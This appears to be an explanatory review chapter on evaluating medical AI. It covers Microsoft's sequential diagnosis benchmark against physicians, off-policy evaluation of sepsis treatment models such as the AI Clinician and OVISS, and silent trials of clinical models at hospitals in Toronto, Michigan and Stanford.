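The choice of cases and of physicians for comparison can matter more than the choice of model. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has language models work like a panel of doctors who decide together which question to ask or test to order next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced it, turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s conference cases into step-by-step exercises. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has access to the full case and provides a fact only when the AI or physician asks for it. This avoids a problem with finished case summaries, which are written after someone has already asked the right questions.

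*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the 21 physicians were all generalists and had worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 included physicians who could consult references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new figures and those for a second set of more typical emergency cases.

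| Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references (2025) | up to 85% | 20% |
| Journal cases, physicians without references (2026) | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and online references (2026) | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% |
| Boston emergency patients at triage, o1 | 67% | 50% and 55% |

The AI's score on the journal cases barely changed between the two versions, but its lead fell from 65 percentage points to 47 once the physicians could look things up. The lead was 33 points on more ordinary cases and 12 to 17 points in the Boston study, which used real records. The Boston result isn't directly comparable, because that study used an older model and a different scoring method. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that an AI looks best when the cases are unusual and it is compared with generalists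 who can't look things up.

Doctors thought the 304 journal cases worth publishing, and KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, calls them highly unusual. In a hospital, several specialists would usually discuss such a patient, but Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians in the study weren't specialists working together. A system that tended to diagnose rare diseases would do well on these cases, and a test without healthy patients can't show how many unnecessary scans that tendency would cause.

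Microsoft's researchers argue that the simulation improves on earlier tests. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that AI models now easily pass the usual multiple-choice tests, but said, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The researchers also estimated the cost of the tests each side ordered, using simulated costs rather than hospital bills, and a cheaper version of the system still solved 81% of the journal cases. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Google has already tested its own diagnostic system, AMIE, in a clinic.

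### What each side knew

A comparison between a physician and a model is also a comparison between the information each had, and that is rarely the same.

| Study | What the AI had | What the physicians had |
|---|---|---|
| Greek triage | Age, symptoms and recorded vital signs | The patient in person |
| Cedars-Sinai Connect | Chat answers and the health record | The same, plus a video visit and the AI's advice |
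| Boston emergency room | Notes and results up to each stage | The same text, without meeting the patient |
| Microsoft's simulation | The Gatekeeper's answers to its questions | The Gatekeeper's answers to theirs |

The treating physician usually knows more about the patient than the model does. Rodman told Narang that he can examine a patient, hear the hesitation in her voice and telephone other people, none of which a language model reading a chart can do. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, some patients gave the physician different answers from those they had typed into the chat, for example about whether they were short of breath. In other cases, the physician could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, such as when a patient had thrush in the mouth. The reviewers gave the physicians credit for this, but they read only a transcript, so they may have missed things the physician saw but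 didn't mention.

A model that reads notes also benefits from what a physician has already chosen to ask and write down. In the Boston study, the triage entries included a presumptive diagnosis, and later entries contained the emergency physician's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment and plan. At those later stages, o1 and the two physicians could partly rely on the treating doctors' thinking. All three had the same text, so the comparison between them is fair, but their accuracy at admission doesn't show what any of them would have achieved alone. The triage result is more impressive because the notes at that stage contained less of the treating doctors' reasoning.

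If the model and the physicians get the same text, the comparison is fair but artificial, because physicians can normally question the patients they diagnose. If the physicians see the patients in person, the comparison stays realistic, but it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from reasoning or from the information each side had. Researchers have to choose between these designs and can only report which one they used.

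### Hindsight and the selection of cases

Reviewers judge the same care differently depending on how they know the case ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

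Hindsight usually counts more against the physician than against the model, because her decision led to the known outcome and nobody followed the model's advice. If a patient went home and came back with a ruptured appendix, a reviewer can see that the physician was wrong to discharge him and can easily imagine that the scan suggested by the model would have saved him. The reviewer can't see the unnecessary scans that the same advice would have caused in other patients.

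Selecting cases by outcome can also favor the model, even if the reviewers are perfectly fair. Suppose a doctor and a model each make mistakes in 10% of 1,000 patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers study only the 100 patients whom the doctor got wrong, the model will be right on about 90 of them, and the researchers could truthfully report that it caught 90% of the doctor's errors. But the model would also be wrong on about 90 of the 900 patients whom the doctor got right. A sample must include both groups to show that the doctor and the model are equally accurate.

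Marks and colleagues selected visits after which something had gone badly. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it exposes reviewers to hindsight bias. The reviewers were told to judge the evidence available at the time, but they had unrestricted access to later hospital records. Some of the 39 missed opportunities may therefore have been harder to spot during the visit than they seemed in review. The Cedars-Sinai reviewers did not see later outcomes, but they did have the transcript of a conversation that took place after the AI gave its advice, so they judged the AI partly on information it never had.

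Knowing how a case turned out is less of a problem when raters are judging whether a list contains the correct diagnosis, as in the Boston study, because nobody can judge that without knowing it. But the raters still had to decide what counted as "very close", and they were two of the study's authors, so it matters that they couldn't tell the lists apart.

Reviewers judging whether a decision was good can read the record only up to the index time and write down a verdict before they see the rest. Researchers can include patients who did well, so that reviewers can't infer a bad outcome from a case being selected. They can also ask for a second verdict after the reviewers have read the whole record and report both, which would show how much hindsight changed the result. These steps take more of the reviewers' time, and the Cedars-Sinai reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each case to give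 a single verdict.

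## Estimating what would have happened had the model's advice been followed

Some models recommend treatments instead of predicting outcomes. Experts can judge whether the advice looks sensible, but a hospital also wants to know whether more patients would survive if doctors followed it. Researchers try to answer this from past records of thousands of deaths and recoveries, but each record shows only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose.

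### Why patients treated "as advised" do better

The obvious approach is to split past patients by whether their doctors happened to do what the model advises, then compare death rates. A study of a written hospital protocol for septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, shows the problem with this. Doctors usually raise the pressure with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. The protocol called for adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports that 30.6% of the 98 patients whose treatment fitted the protocol died, compared with 52.6% of the other 57.

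A patient who never became ill enough to reach the dose at which the protocol calls for vasopressin fits the protocol automatically, as long as nobody gives her the drug. The study's percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 were such patients, so agreement with the protocol was partly a sign of milder illness. After adjustment for several measures of severity, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from the protocol, but de Nadal warns that doctors' reasons for treating and the timing of treatment could explain the difference.

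Bad advice can look good when patients' outcomes are compared by how closely their treatment matched it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) plotted sepsis patients' death rates against the difference between the dose they got and the dose a model recommended. Death rates were lowest where the difference was zero, which seemed to support the model. But the curves looked much the same when the researchers replaced the model's advice with random doses or with no treatment for anyone, and the curves for drugs that raise blood pressure were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any advice that mostly recommends low doses will seem to be right.

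An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are severely ill, and a drug cuts their risk of death from 60% to 40%. The other 800 have a 5% risk of death, which the drug does not change. The model's advice is never to give the drug.

| | Doctor withheld the drug, as advised | Doctor gave the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 38 deaths among 760 | 2 deaths among 40 |
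| Severely ill | 12 deaths among 20 | 72 deaths among 180 |
| All | 50 among 780 (6%) | 74 among 220 (34%) |

Patients treated as the model advised died far less often than other patients, but following its advice for everyone would have raised the number of deaths from 124 to 160.

### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different decision rule, or policy. The most common method, importance weighting, takes the patients whose treatment matched the advice and applies the correction used earlier for untreated risk. In the example, doctors withheld the drug from 20 of the 200 severely ill patients, so each of the 20 counts ten times. The 760 mildly ill patients each count slightly more than once, to stand for 800. The weighted total is 160 deaths, 120 among the severely ill and 40 among the mildly ill, which is correct.

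Intensive care involves a series of decisions, so the weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

w = [p_model(a₁ | s₁) ÷ p_doctors(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [p_model(a_T | s_T) ÷ p_doctors(a_T | s_T)]

estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

Here *s* is the patient's recorded condition at each decision, *a* is the treatment given, and the two probabilities are how often the model and the doctors would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition. *R* is the outcome, scored for example as 1 for survival and 0 for death. If the model recommends only one treatment for each condition, its probability is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement therefore makes the weight zero and removes the patient's whole record from the estimate.

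If doctors agree with the model 80% of the time at each of ten decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that they agree at all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 1,070 of 10,000 records would then show agreement throughout. With 60% agreement at each decision, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, which leaves about 60 records. If 12 of those 60 patients died, the true death rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%.

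Unequal weights make the estimate even less reliable, because a few heavily weighted patients can largely determine it. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example, the 780 matching records provide only as much information as about 350 equally weighted ones.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same collapse in real records. Of 3,855 test patients with sepsis, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the policy their model learned. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients throughout their stays.

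With so few records, the basic formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of *N*, which keeps the result within the range of the observed outcomes but biases it towards the patients who remain. This method made never treating anyone seem better than every other policy, including the doctors' own, because the only patients left were those who had never needed treatment.

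### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Another method uses every record. Researchers train a model to predict what happens to each kind of patient under each treatment, then use it to simulate the new policy. The estimates vary less but are only as accurate as the outcome model. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted for each period before the outcome. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. The outcome model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

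Doubly robust estimates start from the outcome model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of:

predicted outcome under the advice + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome under the treatment given)

Suppose the outcome model in the invented example wrongly assumes that the drug does nothing, and so predicts a 40% risk for untreated severely ill patients. On its own, the model would predict 120 deaths under the never-treat policy, slightly fewer than the 124 that occurred. It predicts 8 deaths among the 20 severely ill patients who went untreated, but 12 died. Each of those four extra deaths counts ten times, which adds 40 deaths and brings the estimate back to 160.

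A doubly robust estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimate of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment is right, but it can mislead if both are poor. In the sepsis data, a doubly robust method favoured the learned policy over the doctors', but the advantage disappeared under weighting alone. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the outcome model's overly optimistic predictions had carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

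### What the records must contain

Like the earlier correction, these methods all fail if the records lack something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity in the invented example, all 780 matching patients would get the same weight, and the never-treat policy would seem to cut deaths from 124 to 64. A doubly robust estimate would be just as wrong, because both of its parts would lack the same information. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore advises treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check, since they all assume that no such factor is missing.

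These methods also need records that include, for every kind of patient, some who got the advised treatment. Without them, a model may even recommend a treatment that was never tried on that kind of patient. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because many such patients died after aggressive treatment and there were almost no untreated ones to compare them with.

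The summary of the patient's condition must also keep the relevant facts. Gottesman's team sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and trained a treatment policy on the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward. The researchers trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients into 750 states, and let the program choose among 25 combinations of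 intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The program earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

They then ran it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Weighted importance sampling gave the doctors' policy a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. If the scores are read as plain averages of +100 for survival and −100 for death, mortality would fall from about 22% to 8%, a very large gain from changing only the doses of fluid and vasopressors. The program recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was also lowest where doctors' doses matched its advice, but random doses had passed the same test in Gottesman's study. Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician co-authored that study, so they knew of these problems.

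Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the program, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the weighting ignored difficult cases. When a very ill patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but not against the program if it would have done something else. They also objected to the four-hour blocks, because a patient's blood pressure could plunge and then recover after a vasopressor, all within one block. The record would then show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure.

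Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted that weighting evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but said this did not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter's team had built a different model, on 5,366 patients who all received both treatments, and had drawn conclusions from one patient's chart.

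Those objections are fair, but the estimate is still unreliable, because a method that ranks giving no treatment above intensive care on these records can't be trusted to rank a third policy correctly. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer matched, so each match multiplies a patient's weight by 20 or more. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

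The AI Clinician has since had limited testing with current patients. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in shadow mode at two hospital trusts. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, that stage showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, and a second stage with 64 participants would test whether the system was practical at the bedside. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists the second stage's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Results from neither stage seem to have been published, and no randomised trial appears to have followed. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists five other sepsis models with the note "Retrospective evaluation only".

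### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
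|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule did better under weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis that weighted patients to adjust for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctor's action matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

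Doctors and the rule are more likely to agree when there are two options per hour than when there are 25 dose combinations. But the rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 patients, and doctors started it in the same hour for only 338 of them, about 4%. The estimate for most patients therefore depends on partial matches and on the statistical model that connects them.

To see how much an unrecorded factor would have to matter, the researchers calculated an E-value. It is the strength with which such a factor would need to be linked to both following the rule and dying, as a risk ratio, to explain the whole result:

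E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Death was common, so the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly √0.81, or 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. By the same formula, a value of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the upper end of the confidence interval to "no effect". The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors had dealt with it. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that antibiotics and culture results were also missing, and conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could have influenced the result.

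The finding also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks, weighted every part of the reward equally, or discounted later rewards more heavily. Murray and colleagues note that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a fall in the norepinephrine dose, so small gains over a stay of up to 120 hours could outweigh a death. They also criticise the simple rules used for comparison, such as waiting for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, because guidelines already suggest starting vasopressin earlier. They find the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest, since pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect.

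Nobody seems to have tested the OVISS rule on current patients, although HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reported that the researchers planned to put it into clinical use. A randomised trial has tested the broader idea of starting vasopressin earlier. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial (VASSPR) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and at 0.4, with death within 28 days as the main outcome. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists the trial's size as 2,050 patients.

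Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported no survival benefit from earlier treatment in a study by Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that earlier vasopressin doesn't lower mortality. This doesn't refute OVISS, because the trial used fixed thresholds, let doctors depart from them, and could have missed a modest benefit. But OVISS would start vasopressin in nearly nine in ten patients, mostly at lower doses than doctors do now. If earlier treatment doesn't help on average, the rule would have to be very good at choosing the right hour for each patient to help.

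### Emulating a trial

Target trial emulation reduces one group of errors. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who is eligible, which strategies to compare, when follow-up starts and what outcome to count. They then follow this protocol as closely as possible using the records.

The start of follow-up is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first six hours, before anyone has received it. Doctors then give it to half of the 900 survivors, and 20% of each half die. The death rate is 20% among patients who got the drug (90 of 450) and 35% among those who didn't (190 of 550). The drug seems to save lives only because patients had to survive six hours to get it, so all 100 early deaths are counted in the untreated group.

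An emulation starts follow-up for every patient when she becomes eligible, for example when shock begins. At that moment, her record is consistent with both "start within six hours" and "don't start within six hours", so researchers can enter a copy of it in each group. They remove a copy when her treatment departs from that group's strategy, and give more weight to similar patients who remain. In this example, the 100 early deaths count in both groups and the false benefit disappears.

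Emulation doesn't supply missing information about why doctors treated one patient and not another. Researchers can test for bias from this by emulating a trial that has already finished. For example, they could compare starting vasopressin at 0.1 and 0.4 in the OVISS records and see whether they get VASSPR's result. If they found a large benefit where the trial found none, there would be little reason to trust an estimate of the benefit of the model's rule from the same records.

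### Doctors who differ in habit

Natural experiments can help when doctors' reasons for treatment decisions are unrecorded. The earlier study of heart tests compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Researchers can study treatments the same way if patients reach doctors more or less at random. They compare all the patients of doctors who usually start vasopressin early with all the patients of doctors who usually start it late, so a patient's group does not depend on her own severity.

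If the early-starting doctors treat 60% of their patients and 35% die, while the others treat 30% and 37% die, the estimated effect is:

(35% − 37%) ÷ (60% − 30%) = −6.7 percentage points

That would mean about seven fewer deaths per 100 additional patients treated. Researchers evaluating a model could instead group doctors by how often their decisions for other patients match the model's advice.

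This method has the same weaknesses as the comparison of shifts. Doctors who start treatment early might also give better care in other ways, and the method can't estimate the effect of advice that no doctor follows. It would also take about 9,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a two-percentage-point difference in mortality.

### When an estimate justifies a trial

Off-policy evaluation costs little and exposes nobody to risk. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should use it more often before expensive trials, along with checks for unrecorded factors. Its results can justify a trial when the model's advice stays close to what doctors already do and the effective sample still includes a good number of deaths. The model's estimated advantage should also hold up under different estimators and reasonable changes to the reward. Absurd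 policies, such as treating nobody, should score worse under the same method, and the model should beat a sensible simple rule. If these conditions aren't met, a high score is weak evidence, and it is safer to improve the data or narrow the question before running a trial.

By this standard, the AI Clinician's result justified running it silently but not letting it influence doses. The case for a trial was stronger for OVISS, because doctors already use vasopressin and disagree about when to start it. Its researchers call for randomised trials before bedside use. After VASSPR, a trial of the rule should probably compare it with a fixed dose threshold as well as with ordinary care, because ordinary care varies a lot between hospitals.

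These estimates alone cannot justify putting a treatment model into routine use, partly because they assume that doctors follow its advice exactly. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 past patients favored their sepsis model over the doctors overall, but the advantage disappeared in several groups of complex cases. They then gave six complex written cases to 228 intensive care physicians and had five experts rate every possible treatment. Always following the model's single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions, while physicians without the recommendation chose the best treatment in 47.1%.

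Physicians who saw the recommendation reached 56.3%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better plan, although their lead over unaided physicians could have been due to chance. An estimate from old records would have missed both the model's weakness in difficult cases and how physicians compensated for it.

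## Running a silent trial on current patients

The estimates in the previous section come from records that researchers extracted long after the patients' care ended. Those records can differ from the data a hospital has while it is still treating someone. A silent trial tests the model on the data available during treatment but hides its output from clinicians, so the model's errors don't affect patients' care.

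### A model that failed on new patients

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a failure at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. These infants usually have repeated scans for several years, and some also have painful tests that involve radiation. A reliable early prediction of who will need surgery could spare many infants these scans and tests.

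On a random fifth of the original images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images from new clinic visits while the doctors treated the infants as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. JPEG compression slightly alters a picture, and the model had apparently come to depend on those alterations. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model solved most of the problem. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. But giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney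 had raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial (523 scans) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With age, side and JPEG conversion | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on both sets of images | Second silent trial (711 scans) | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

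The 0.85 is weak evidence, because the researchers tested the repair on the same images they had used to find it. The 0.91 is stronger because it comes from a second silent trial. But only 28 infants in that trial had an obstruction, and the analysis treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent, so the reported confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.94 is probably too narrow. In addition, the reference standard was the decision to operate, which varies with surgeons' judgement and parents' preferences.

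### The procedure

Researchers begin by freezing the model, including the program that prepares the inputs, the alert threshold and, for a language model, the exact version and prompts. If they have to change something, as in Toronto, they need to test the changed model on new patients.

Developers then connect the model to the live data. Hospitals often copy their working records into a separate research database, and developers usually train models on the copy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that new entries at the University of Michigan took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the team had to build a second, faster feed for current patients. The live system also needs a rule for which patients to include, and the rule can use only what staff know at the time. The Michigan team had identified inpatients in the old records by a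 code that can change later, but for current patients they used the hospital's live census.

Each prediction goes into a file with the patient's identifier, the time, the model version and the inputs the model received. Storing the inputs is important because the patient's record will change. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford that does this and later runs a second program to look up each patient's outcome and match it to the stored prediction. Failures need recording too. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) presents software that three institutions used for a silent trial of a model that predicts a gene mutation from microscope slides. The software logs failed and repeated runs as well as results, so researchers can work out how many eligible patients got a prediction and how long it took. At Michigan, the live feed failed on 10 of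 356 days. In a fair analysis, a sick patient who got no score counts as missed, because in real use no alert would have gone out.

The outcome data in a silent trial come from ordinary care, so they have many of the same gaps as old records. Michigan's model predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, and staff tested for it only when they suspected it. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking a sample of patients by hand, including some whom the model didn't flag. A silent trial avoids one distortion because nobody sees the model's output, so it can't lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, although doctors' usual treatment can still prevent it.

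The last step is to decide whether to go further, using a rule the researchers wrote down before the trial. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing this decision on the silent results where possible, rather than the retrospective results. The rule should cover false alarms as well as missed cases. In Toronto, the researchers set the threshold to reach a sensitivity of 90%, because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful. The failed model had a sensitivity of 100%, so it would have passed a rule based on sensitivity alone.

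For the invented model that predicts lung clots, the rule might be to continue only if the true sensitivity is very likely above 75%, at least one alert in five is correct, and 95% of predictions arrive within ten minutes. If the model found 88 of 100 clots, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 80% to 93%, so it would meet the first condition. If it found 22 of 25, its sensitivity would also be 88%, but the interval would be about 70% to 96%, so it would fail that condition.

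### How long to run it

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. If an emergency department sees 20 breathless patients a day and 5% of them have a clot, reaching the common minimum of 100 patients with the outcome would take 100 days. The last patient's six-week follow-up would bring the total to nearly five months.

The outcome can be much more or less common in a silent trial than in old records. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (2021) describes a silent test of a chest X-ray model that began in May 2020. In about a month the model processed 375 exams, and 38 of the patients (10.1%) deteriorated within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test. Observing 100 such outcomes would have taken about 490 exams at the retrospective rate, but about 990 at the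 rate in the silent test. Running a trial until it reaches a planned number of outcomes is therefore safer than setting an end date.

Silent trials can be short. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues tested 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal. Each model ran when a clinician signed an order for the test, and the test result was the outcome. Abnormal results were common, and the models for blood count results alone covered almost 19,000 patients in five weeks.

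Detecting a small loss of accuracy takes much longer. The Michigan trial ran for nearly a year and included 26,864 hospital stays, but only 188 patients developed the infection. The AUROC was 0.011 lower than in the previous year's records, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.033 higher to 0.056 lower. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many infections in both periods.

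### When the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger

A silent trial raises an ethical problem if a stored score suggests that a patient is in danger and her doctors don't know it. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, so the researchers and the ethics committee have to agree in advance on what to do.

Researchers keep a trial silent partly because they don't yet know whether the warnings are right. At Michigan, only 2.6% of the patients above the alert threshold developed the infection, so doctors would have received about 38 warnings for each infection. Some could have led to unnecessary isolation or treatment, and each would have changed the care that the trial was supposed to leave unchanged.

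This argument weakens as evidence grows that the model is accurate. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (2018), an article on the ethics of predicting suicide, suggests that if an AI system's predictions are reliable and valid, the danger may count as foreseeable, which calls for action to protect the patient. On that view, researchers who already have convincing results shouldn't keep a silent trial running just to collect more data.

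In the simplest arrangement, nobody looks at individual scores until the outcomes are known. The Michigan team kept the scores on a secure server that clinical staff could not access. Keeping the trial silent is harder when people check the model's outputs as they arrive, because a checker may notice something the treating doctors missed, such as bleeding on a scan. The researchers can name an independent clinician to review such cases and contact the treating doctor if the record or scan would be worrying even without the score. They can then report the results with and without those patients.

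Patients don't usually give individual consent to a silent trial. In one Boston trial, the ethics boards waived consent because the risk was minimal and nobody's care changed. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) notes that such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, but the board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device, and the researchers must check for bias between groups of patients. Some patients may still want to be told. In Toronto, 68% of 44 families supported using AI in their child's care. Those who didn't worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

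### Why the results differ from earlier ones

Accuracy can fall in a silent trial because the patients have changed, because doctors now work differently, or because the live data differ from the archive. The Michigan researchers separated the third cause from the first two by extracting the same patients' data again from the research database after the trial year ended and running the same model on it.

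| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same data source for different patients, so the difference between them reflects changes in patients and practice. The last two rows cover the same patients, so their difference comes from the live feed. The AUROC rose slightly between the years, even though the second year was during the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell by 0.016 with the live feed. Almost all of the worsening in the Brier score, for which lower is better, happened between the years.

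Ötles and colleagues conclude that the live feed reduced the model's ability to rank patients more than changes in patients and practice did. This was an important finding in 2021, when most researchers blamed falling accuracy on such changes, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so predicting 0.7% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's Brier scores were much higher in both years because its risk scores were far too high to be read as probabilities.

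The researchers then looked for the inputs responsible. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the later extract, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. Using data from the first half of the trial, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the later versions. Replacing the data on medications from earlier hospital visits raised the AUROC most, from 0.769 to 0.787.

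Some of the differences came from faults the team could fix, such as two programs that processed ward locations differently. Others arose because staff and software keep changing a record after the first entry. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the result. Doctors also cancel drug orders or change their dates, so the team switched from using drug orders to using records of the drugs staff had given, which are entered later but change less. Any hospital that stores its live inputs can repeat the comparison. At Michigan, most changes to the record came within 30 days of discharge.

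Losses like these are common but vary in size. At Stanford, all 12 models had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower in the silent trial than on old records. Corbin and colleagues suggest much the same causes but didn't separate their effects. They found that the models were more accurate for patients with more of the inputs available.

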